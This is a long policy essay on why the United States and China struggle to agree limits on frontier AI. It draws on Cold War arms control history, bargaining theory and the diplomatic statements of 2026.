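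Lack of political will therefore looks like the better explanation. Trump repeatedly said that he wanted fewer nuclear weapons, but the US government as a whole was not committed to that goal, and officials of both American parties had been moving towards a larger arsenal. The two countries also did not agree on a remedy. Washington wanted China in any future deal, while Moscow wanted Britain and France. Ifft also saw little or no evidence, apart from Trump's statements, that Putin intended to make deep cuts. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but reached no new arms control agreement.

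### What Trump and Xi have said about limiting AI

Trump has been far less open to limits on AI than to limits on nuclear weapons. On the day of the September summit he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026) quotes him as then saying that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" and would not allow it.

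Reports differ on whether Trump said he opposed "globalist" regulation or robust regulation. A Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), says "globalist", and EconoTimes also describes his target as global rules. A president who objects to rules written by international bodies might still accept a deal with China alone, while one who objects to all robust regulation would not. The rest of his sentence, about anything that would control AI, points to the broader objection.

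Xi has spoken more favourably about cooperation. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, and in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reports, he urged the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But China gives up little by making these statements while the American president refuses limits. Xi has not publicly named any restriction he would accept on Chinese developers. In his speech to the wider Shenzhen gathering, he called AI an engine of growth and urged countries to adopt it more widely. China also objects to American controls on chip exports, so Xi may want cooperation partly to reduce restrictions on Chinese companies.

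By the four-part definition, the two governments lacked the political will for a treaty limiting frontier AI. Trump's opposition was enough to block one. The leaders also had no common view of the problem. Post and colleagues treat shared vocabulary as a sign that decision-makers are converging. In September, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But agreeing on the term did not settle whether the danger lay in the technology or in the rival's possession of it.

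There was more will for narrower measures. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy had "nothing to do with" the understanding that humans should stay involved in major military operations. Neither government has to give up a more capable model to accept that rule, so the president who rejects regulation in general can support it. The two countries have also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan would give officials a formal agenda to which they could add AI limits if either leader wanted to.

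In September 2026, leaders of AI companies added to the pressure for limits by calling for development to slow down. At that month's summit, according to The Business Times, Trump and Xi for the first time jointly addressed warnings from Silicon Valley executives and some American policymakers that AI could threaten humanity. Executives can't bind a government, but they are an important constituency, and their calls weaken the argument that restraint would be imposed on unwilling companies. The tests of commitment apply to them too. An executive who calls for a slowdown that the president has ruled out risks little. A company would give stronger evidence of commitment by accepting a limit that hurts its business, or by supporting a specific law that would bind it.

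### Does political will have to come first?

If leaders share a goal, the wording of a treaty may be the easier part. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, negotiated in ten days in Moscow in 1963, supports this view. Weisiger also argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter. On this view, helping leaders understand the danger should come before drafting a treaty.

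A more pessimistic argument is based on national interests. The American government sees its lead in AI as a source of security, and China wants to catch up. If those interests conflict, explaining the risks better cannot create a shared goal, and diplomats should settle for narrow agreements that do not restrict the race. Events in 2026 fit this argument well. But interests depend partly on what leaders believe, and a government that came to expect its own most advanced systems to escape its control would have less reason to want to be first.

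Both arguments understate how much a possible solution can contribute to political will. Leaders rarely commit to solving a problem when nobody can show them a solution that might work. The Moscow negotiators could finish quickly because their governments had spent five years finding out which tests they could monitor and which they would argue about. Officials and researchers could do the same for AI without a president's enthusiasm, by testing ways to inspect data centres and drafting limits of different strengths. This work can't overcome a leader's refusal, but it matters because public attention to a crisis fades quickly, and a government that starts it only after an accident may not finish before its leaders lose interest.

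## Hostility between rivals and the gap between leader and follower

Leaders who want a limit on AI may still refuse to agree to one with a particular rival. They may fear that the rival will cheat, or they may expect it to comply but gain more from the deal than they do. Both objections can sound like plain hostility, but reassurance that the rival will comply can help only with the first.

### Distrust and relative gains

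The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Jervis described two versions, as Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. In the first, each state prefers to arm whatever its rival does. In the second, known as a stag hunt, each state prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from its rival.

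The stag hunt shows what distrust can do by itself. Suppose mutual restraint on AI is worth 3 units to a government, racing is worth 0, and holding back while the rival races costs 5. If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint pays when

3*q* − 5(1 − *q*) > 0,

which means that *q* must be above 0.625. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and the rival may feel the same way. Evidence that raised its estimate to 70% would change its decision.

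Relative gains are what one party gains from a deal compared with the other. In the invented example below, a leader and a follower in AI both benefit from a limit, and neither expects the other to cheat.

| Outcome | Leader's gain | Follower's gain | Difference for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep the limit | 3 | 8 | −5 |

Suppose a deal gains the leader 3 units and the follower 5 more than that. A leader that cares only about its own gain will sign. If it also subtracts *k* units for every unit by which the follower gains more, the deal is worth 3 − 5*k* to it, and it will refuse when *k* is above 0.6, even if monitoring is perfect. Governments usually have a low *k* towards allies, who are unlikely to use an advantage against them, and a high one towards a country they might have to fight.

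Compensation might remove the leader's objection that the follower gains more. If the follower handed over trade concessions worth 2.5 units, each side would gain 5.5. Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that rivals can compensate each other this way. In practice, it is hard to find a trade concession that makes up for a lasting loss of military power.

### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought that hostility puts worthwhile agreements out of reach altogether. Gray, in *House of Cards* (1992), called this the Arms Control Paradox. Laid out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

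1. States arm because they have political conflicts. The weapons are a symptom.
2. The more motivated two states are to fight each other, the less interested they are in significant limits.
3. States without a serious conflict do not threaten each other, so limits on their weapons achieve little.
4. Therefore arms control is available only when nobody needs it.

Gray concluded that agreements must be "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase he borrowed from the columnist George Will. On this view, treaties reflect relations between countries but do not improve them.

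*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) applies the argument to Russia and China. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States wants to preserve the present international order, while Russia and China want to replace it. They are building up their militaries for that purpose, so they will not accept meaningful limits on them. The United States could easily reach agreements with Britain or France but does not need them. Trachtenberg would still talk to Russia and China but not negotiate with them, because the United States tends to delay or cancel weapons programmes while negotiating over them.

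Premise 2 is the weak point. Hostile states may be less willing to accept limits, but not wholly unwilling. Two governments can be ready to fight over territory and still want to avoid an accidental war. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) notes that Schelling and Morton Halperin, another Cold War strategist, wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. Enemies have far more use for these benefits than friends do. If the need for limits rises with hostility while willingness falls, the prospects for agreement are best between moderately hostile states.

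Premise 3 has better support. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had strongly favoured binding treaties during the Cold War decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures would reduce nuclear dangers faster. Once the two sides were on better terms, long negotiations and ratification fights seemed less worthwhile.

### What hostile states agreed in 1972

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) are a good test of the paradox. In May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. Less than three weeks earlier, while the United States was at war with North Vietnam, Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnamese harbours where Soviet ships unloaded supplies.

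Gray's defenders can reply that the superpowers were already in a period of détente, or reduced tension. But if every signed treaty counts as proof that relations were good enough, no case could contradict the paradox. Testing the paradox fairly requires other evidence of hostility. The superpowers had thousands of nuclear weapons for use against each other, so they were hostile by any ordinary standard.

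The treaty may also have mattered, since neither country built a nationwide missile defence in the almost 30 years it was in force. Trachtenberg sees it as a Soviet success, arguing that Moscow wanted to hold back American technology and that its largest build-up of missiles for attacking American forces came after the signing. That is a fair criticism of Americans who had expected the treaty to discourage such a build-up, but we cannot infer from it how many missiles the Soviet Union would have built if it had also needed to overwhelm American defences.

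The United States was seeking an advantage too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) distinguishes three reasons for limiting weapons. Some people want disarmament, to weaken the industries and interest groups they blame for war. Others want stability, so they try to restrict weapons that reward striking first. A third group wants advantage, because it thinks peace depends on keeping trustworthy states stronger than dangerous ones. Governments often pursue more than one of these aims in the same treaty.

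In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that superior American electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted a system with a dozen major sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they supported a treaty that would hold the Soviets to roughly what Congress would fund. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted a strict limit because they thought missile defences made the nuclear balance less stable.

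When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon tried to get four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon eventually accepted that Moscow would agree only to equal numbers. But the Pentagon had secured the right to keep testing, research new kinds of defence and withdraw. In December 2001, when many conservatives thought the technology was ready, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

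Maurer relies mostly on American records because evidence on Soviet motives is limited. Still, the American evidence shows that wanting to get ahead of a rival can be a reason to sign. Two rivals can even both expect an advantage if they value different things or make different forecasts. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States got a ten-to-six advantage over Japan in battleship tonnage. In return, it promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage closer to home.

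### The Baruch Plan

Such a bargain is harder to strike when one side has a weapon and the other has none. In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a United Nations commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mining, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were in place.

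A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls.

Both plans ended with no country having the bomb, but they exposed different countries to danger along the way. Under the American plan, inspectors would have been inside the Soviet Union while the United States still had its weapons. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which did exist. President Harry Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm.

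Even when complete, the American plan would have left the United States with an advantage. Only the Americans would have known from experience how to make a bomb, so they could have rearmed first if the system collapsed. In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

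Smaller, matched steps would have reduced the danger to each side during the transition. They might not have been enough, because Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb and may have been unwilling to stop on any terms.

### Who gains if AI development slows?

An agreement to slow AI could favour either the leader or the follower, depending on its terms. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test, the follower's scores 90, and each country normally gains 2 points a month. The follower is therefore five months behind. The table shows where they would stand after six months under four rules.

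| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 112 | 102 | 10 points, or five months |
| Both freeze where they are | 100 | 90 | 10 points, for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Nobody may go above 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Both halve their pace | 106 | 96 | 10 points, or ten months |

A freeze prevents the follower from catching up, while a ceiling that at first stops only the leader lets the follower catch up. If both sides halve their pace, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower takes twice as long to reach the leader's current level. That delay matters if the advantage comes from reaching a capability first.

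Estimates of the real gap run from about three months to more than seven. The research group Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. This is the most direct measure of the gap between the countries, but it is now a year old.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure for a slightly different gap, the one between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models that companies have released. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Because one model is Chinese and the other American, the figure is also a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.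 The true gap would be smaller if China had a stronger closed model, and could be larger if American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day every day after that. Epoch AI separately found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, whichever country they came from. The choice of test affects the measured gap too. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

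If the US lead is only a few months, a six-month ceiling on the best models could remove most or all of it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has made a similar argument against regulation, saying it could let China overtake the United States and that the country that leads in AI "wins". But model scores leave out other American advantages, including access to the most advanced chips, which US-led restrictions deny to China.

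US chip restrictions also affect what kind of slowdown China would accept. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and said this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions, which would protect the American lead during a slowdown. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

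### Would China sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI agreements for two reasons. First, they say, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Second, they argue that China gains if everyone else slows down because it is behind in advanced models and chips.

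The first reason is distrust, and the evidence for it is indirect. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, and Soviet cheating on arms control. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI. Espionage is weak evidence of whether a state would keep a treaty, since governments routinely spy on countries while observing treaties with them. The second reason, relative gains, would apply even if China kept every promise.

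The Soviet precedent is more troubling. After joining the 1972 ban on biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to make them. That treaty had no inspections, so the case shows the danger of relying on a hostile government's word but doesn't show what the same government would do under close monitoring. With the Treaty of Versailles, by contrast, other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, by Dodge and Hochberg's own account.

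Dodge and Hochberg think nobody could verify an AI agreement with a hostile government, and would instead use strict export controls to deny China chips, software and expertise. But to enforce those controls, officials would have to track many of the same chips they would track to verify an agreement, and Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement is leaky. They are right that export controls don't need China's consent, but they are less convincing when they treat tracking chips as practical for export controls and hopeless for an agreement.

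Chinese officials present their position differently. On 23 October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to develop and govern AI together and keep it under human control. He also said that AI development should be inclusive, and proposed that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The foreign ministry had answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

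A government might say all this because it feared losing control of AI, or because it wanted shared technology and a slower rival. Washington could learn more by proposing a limit that would burden both countries, such as inspections of each country's largest data centres. By accepting, China would give up some of the secrecy it would need to cheat, though this would not prove that it meant to comply for good, because it could still have reason to break the deal later.

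### When a shared danger is large enough

Relative gains matter less when a limit protects both countries from the same disaster. In the earlier payoff table, the leader gains 3 and the follower 8. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth −2 to the leader, so it refuses. But if each country would lose 200 units in an AI disaster, and the limit also makes that disaster two percentage points less likely, each gains another 4. The difference between their gains stays at 5, and the deal is now worth +2 to the leader.

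McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a similar logic led the Cold War superpowers to reduce their weapons while still competing, and that it could make the AI race safer. McNamara suggests adapting a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One government makes a small concession, invites the other to match it, and goes further only if the other does. This could build trust at low risk, but it would not by itself persuade a leader to accept a rule that helped the follower more.

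The argument also fails if each government sees only the other's AI as the danger, because fear then gives each a reason to race. Dasdan rates AI as less favourable for coordination than successful past arms control on most of eight dimensions, though these ratings are qualitative and come from one analyst.

Governments may recognise a common danger more easily in particular areas. Before the September summit, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for the two countries to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology. A warning about an escaped model or a cyberattack can help both countries while barely changing the gap between their best models. Because a cap on training changes that gap, leaders would have to see a much larger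 shared danger before accepting one.

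## Misread red lines

Even if two governments fear the same disaster enough that some limit on AI would suit them both, their negotiators still have to find that limit. Neither side will say how far it would really go, so each has to judge from the other's announcements. The term "red line" adds to the confusion because people use it both for a bargaining position and for conduct that a treaty would forbid.

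| Term | What it describes | Example from nuclear testing | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation point | The worst deal a party would really take | The fewest inspections a president would accept in private | The lowest compute cap a leader could live with |
| Negotiating red line | A limit that a party announces in the talks | A refusal to allow more than three inspections a year | A refusal to let foreign inspectors into data centres |
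| Behavioural red line | Conduct that the treaty would forbid | Exploding a nuclear device in the atmosphere | Letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons |

Two governments can share a behavioural red line but have very different negotiating red lines. For example, both might want to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, but one might refuse to let anyone examine its launch systems.

Announcing a limit can also change it. In the compute-cap example, country A would accept a cap as low as 2 and country B one as high as 6. If A's president bluffs by promising voters never to go below 5, and breaking the promise would be worse for the president than losing the treaty, A's actual reservation point rises to 5. A similar bluff by B's leader never to go above 4 would leave no cap that both countries would accept.

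### Why each side overstates its limit

The political scientist James Fearon set out the underlying problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so some settlement should usually suit both sides better than fighting. But each government has private information, such as how much it would sacrifice to win, and it gains by exaggerating, so its rival has little reason to believe what it says. Treaty talks have the same difficulty. If B believed whatever A said about its own lowest acceptable cap, A would say 5.9 regardless of the true figure.

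Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a bargaining game in 1983 that shows how much harm this can do. Suppose A wants B to admit inspectors to its data centres and offers looser chip export controls in return. The inspections are worth *v* to A, and B would accept them for no less than *c*, both measured on the same scale as A's concession. Each government knows its own number, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A gives a mediator a sealed offer, and B gives a sealed demand. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they make the deal at the midpoint between the two. Otherwise the talks end.

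If both were honest, they would agree whenever *v* exceeded *c*, which happens half the time. But A can pay less by offering less than *v*, and B can earn more by asking for more than *c*. In the game's linear equilibrium, where each side follows a straight-line rule and neither can do better by changing its rule alone, A offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and B asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

| Value to A | Cost to B | A offers | B asks | Result |
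|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | Deal at 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | No deal, although both could have gained |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.65 | No deal, and none was possible |

A's rule comes from weighing two effects. If B follows its own rule, its price is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. When A raises its offer *x* slightly, it wins the extra deals in which B asks for about *x*, each worth *v* − *x*. But the midpoint rises too, so A pays half of the increase in every deal it would have made anyway, which means whenever B asks for something between 1/4 and *x*. The best offer balances the two:

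*v* − *x* = ½(*x* − ¼),

which gives *x* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same reasoning from B's side gives B's rule.

Under these rules, the governments agree only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. On a square with *v* along one side and *c* along the other, those cases form a right triangle with two sides of length 3/4, so they make up ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32, or about 28%, of all cases. The governments therefore miss seven of every 16 deals that would have benefited both. The missed deals offer the least benefit, however, so the governments still capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the total benefit that honest bargaining would bring.

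A cleverer mediator could not do better. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general theorem with these assumptions:

1. Two parties bargain over one concession, and each tries to maximise its average gain.
2. Each knows its own value or cost but only the odds for the other's, and neither figure gives any clue to the other.
3. The possible values and costs are continuous ranges that overlap, so a deal might or might not benefit both.
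4. Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
5. Nobody outside the talks adds money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can lead the parties to agree whenever value exceeds cost and only then. In the example where values and costs from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the same 84% of the possible benefit is the most any procedure can capture.

Treaty talks don't match all of these assumptions. Governments bargain for years over many subjects, and an accident that frightens one may well frighten the other. The third assumption matters most. If everyone knew that A would give at least 0.6 for inspections and that B would accept 0.5 or less for allowing them, a mediator could propose 0.55 and both would agree, without either revealing its exact limit. An obvious danger can therefore help governments reach a deal even if they keep bluffing about how much they fear it.

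A government can also make its statements more believable by doing something that a bluffer has reason to avoid. For example, a government that says it would accept inspections could first open one of its own data centres to inspectors. A government that planned to refuse inspections later would be giving away secrets for no benefit.

### How many inspections did Arthur Dean offer?

Negotiators of a nuclear test ban misunderstood each other about a number. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil. Burr and Montford (2003) explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that American officials usually spoke of 20 visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet negotiators had usually offered three, but they withdrew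 that offer in late 1961.

Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, discussed inspections with Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York on 30 October and 7 November 1962. Soviet officials later said that Dean had named two to four inspections as acceptable. The Americans denied this in two accounts that do not quite match. One is a letter in *Telegram 3127 from New York* (Dean, 1963). The other is a statement that William Foster, the American delegate, made in Geneva in March 1963, reproduced in *Disto 1129 from Geneva* (U.S. State Department).

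| Account | First meeting | Second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet claim | Dean said two to four inspections would do | |
| Dean's letter | Kuznetsov suggested two or three, and Dean replied "emphatically no" | Kuznetsov would allow two or three at most; Dean wanted about eight to ten |
| Foster's statement | Kuznetsov rejected inspections; Dean mentioned "a small number" without a figure | Kuznetsov still rejected inspections; Dean suggested about eight to ten |

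The phrase "a small number" may have started the misunderstanding. According to Dean, Kuznetsov reminded him of it at the second meeting, and Dean explained what "small" meant. He began with a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists had counted at most 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which gave 20. He said better instruments would let the United States go somewhat below 12, but nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. Someone who wanted to hear "three" could easily have heard it in "small" at the first meeting, but much less easily in this explanation.

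According to Foster's statement, a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev approached Dean's colleague Alexander Akalovsky after the second meeting to check the figure of eight to ten inspections, and Akalovsky confirmed it. Yet on 19 December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering two or three, as though that would satisfy the Americans. Kennedy answered nine days later that he needed eight to ten.

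The American documents don't show what Kuznetsov reported to Moscow. Perhaps Khrushchev believed the first report and treated the second as haggling. That would have been reasonable, because Washington had already come down from 20, and early in 1963 it came down again, to seven. Khrushchev may also have found it useful to present his own concession as something the Americans had asked for. Foster conceded that there might have been "some misunderstanding", but argued that there could be none after Kennedy's letter.

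Khrushchev seems to have been sincerely angry. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, heard about it from a Soviet contact named Zhukov. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Zhukov insisted Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three automatic seismic stations would fully meet American requirements. Cousins later described an April 1963 talk in which Khrushchev himself complained that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because that would bring a treaty, and then the Americans had asked for eight. Khrushchev said that he had been made to look foolish and that it would not happen again.

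This is the best evidence that the error did harm, but it comes from a speaker who had a stake in the matter, and a sympathetic go-between relayed it. *The improbable triumvirate* (Cousins, 1971) attributes the hopeful mood of 1963 largely to Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII, so Cousins was inclined to explain events by what leaders thought of one another.

### Would they have agreed without the error?

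The two sides probably would not have agreed on a complete test ban. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was privately willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two countries could agree on how to carry them out. Khrushchev would not go above three. If five and three were the real limits, no number was acceptable to both sides, and knowing each other's limits would only have ended the talks sooner.

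Khrushchev's limit might have been lower without the misunderstanding. In a July 1962 telegram reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, predicted that Khrushchev would accept no more than one or two inspections a year "and probably none". Thompson thought that Khrushchev wanted above all to hide Soviet weakness, and Khrushchev later wrote much the same in his memoirs. If Khrushchev put three inspections to his ministers only because he thought three would settle the matter, an accurate report might have prevented that concession. But the misunderstanding then made a second concession harder.

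The two sides also disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Dean recalled Soviet officials describing their two or three inspections as "invitational", whereas the United States wanted inspections that the host could not refuse. He added that two or three would amount to one in practice, because the United States would never dare to use its last and would have to argue over the rest.

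Suppose, for illustration, that one of 60 unidentified tremors in a year is a secret test. Inspectors who visit eight sites at random have a 13% chance of visiting the right one. If better data and a free choice of site let them narrow the list to 12, three inspections give them a 25% chance. Negotiators might therefore have found acceptable terms by trading fewer inspections for better ones, even though their positions on the number of inspections did not overlap.

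Nobody explored this trade properly, because the two sides disagreed about what to discuss first. The Americans wanted to settle the arrangements for inspections before the Soviet bloc's preferred topic, the number of inspections. In April 1963 the Czechoslovak delegate in Geneva called a quota of inspections the key to all other outstanding problems, according to the United Nations' *ENDC/PV.119*. That month the American and British ambassadors brought Khrushchev a new plan for inspections, but the State Department said they had not discussed a specific number with him, according to The Press' *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963).

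Kennedy also had opponents at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing, and Burr and Montford judge that the Chiefs' testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. In the Senate hearing record *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, an administration witness promised that the United States would never enter into an "illusory" set of obligations on such a sensitive subject. Even if Kennedy could accept five inspections, a treaty may have needed more to win 67 votes in the Senate.

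Kennedy and Khrushchev both seem to have wanted some kind of treaty. Kennedy was willing to accept fewer inspections than he publicly demanded, and Khrushchev offered inspections he disliked. They reached a treaty in July 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which the inspections were meant to detect. An essay in The New York Review of Books called disarmament negotiations "a theater of delusion", with the 1963 treaty as the outstanding example. If the talks were only a performance, it hardly mattered who misheard whom, but that view is difficult to square with the concessions both leaders were willing to make.

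### An undefined missile at Vladivostok

Negotiators can also misread each other after they have agreed, if each side understands a word in the agreement differently. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and settled the outline of a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers. The count also included missiles carried by bombers if their range was above 600 kilometres. The Americans took this to mean only ballistic missiles, which fly in a high arc, but the Soviet side took it to include cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft.

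If the United States had put 20 long-range cruise missiles on each of 100 bombers, the bombers and their missiles would have counted as 100 weapons under the American reading, one for each bomber. The missiles alone would have used up 2,000 of the 2,400 allowed under the Soviet reading.

The two countries did not finish the treaty, known as SALT II, until 1979. They compromised by counting each bomber with long-range cruise missiles once towards the overall total and also towards a lower limit of 1,320, which included missiles carrying several warheads. The cruise missile does not account for the whole delay, because the two countries had other disputes in those years, including one over a Soviet bomber that the Americans called Backfire.

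This may not have been a misunderstanding, since the two governments wanted different things. American cruise missiles were improving quickly, which gave the Pentagon a reason to keep them outside the limit and Moscow a reason to count them. A precise text in 1974 would have exposed the conflict and might have prevented any agreement at Vladivostok. The vague text let the leaders agree on the main totals, but each government could later feel that the other was going back on its word. A dispute over the word "laboratory" did similar damage at the Reykjavik summit in 1986.

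### What Washington and Beijing wrote in September 2026

After the September summit, the American and Chinese governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
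| The next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The difference over dates is trivial. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. A session in November would satisfy both, and by December the two texts would have called for the same thing. Both refer to a "next" exchange because the trade teams had already discussed AI before the summit. China's commerce ministry called that discussion the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

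The White House had announced "super intelligence" as the agreed term, but Beijing kept writing "AI" in its own statements. Three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesperson offered exchanges through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to the headline of Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting in November, Xi spoke of the risks of artificial intelligence, while Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

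None of this prevents officials from talking, since both governments know they mean the same technology, but the confusion could matter in a binding text. Suppose a treaty required each country to report "serious SI incidents", and an ordinary coding model then broke into a bank. A government that preferred to stay silent could say the model was not a superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A one-sentence definition would remove that excuse, and drafters should be able to agree on it easily, because neither country gains anything lasting from the confusion.

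The missing details are a bigger problem than the labels. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert. If one government expects an answer within an hour and the other considers a reply within a week prompt, the first may mistake an innocent delay for a cover-up.

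### "Human control" and "anquan"

Both governments say people must stay in charge of AI, but they word it differently. Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain "under human control", according to Xinhua. Nine days earlier, Bessent had spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he said humans should be "involved" in military decisions.

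Suppose an air-defence system picks a target and fires unless an officer objects within ten seconds. The officer is involved, but whether the officer's judgment determines the outcome depends on how much anyone can judge in that time. "Human control" might mean that a person approves each shot, that a person can switch the system off, or only that commanders decided when and where to use it. So each government could sign a text about human control and go on building the system it had already planned.

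A narrower rule can avoid much of this difficulty. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Control" is no better defined there, but the rule applies to a single, rare and recognisable decision, so there is far less room to disagree about its scope.

Translation causes a separate problem because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking specialists usually distinguish. They use "safety" for accidents and unintended model behavior, and "security" for attackers, theft and threats to the state. An American who reads Xi's warning about the "security risks" of AI in Xinhua's English report may think of hackers and spies, though a translator could equally have written "safety risks".

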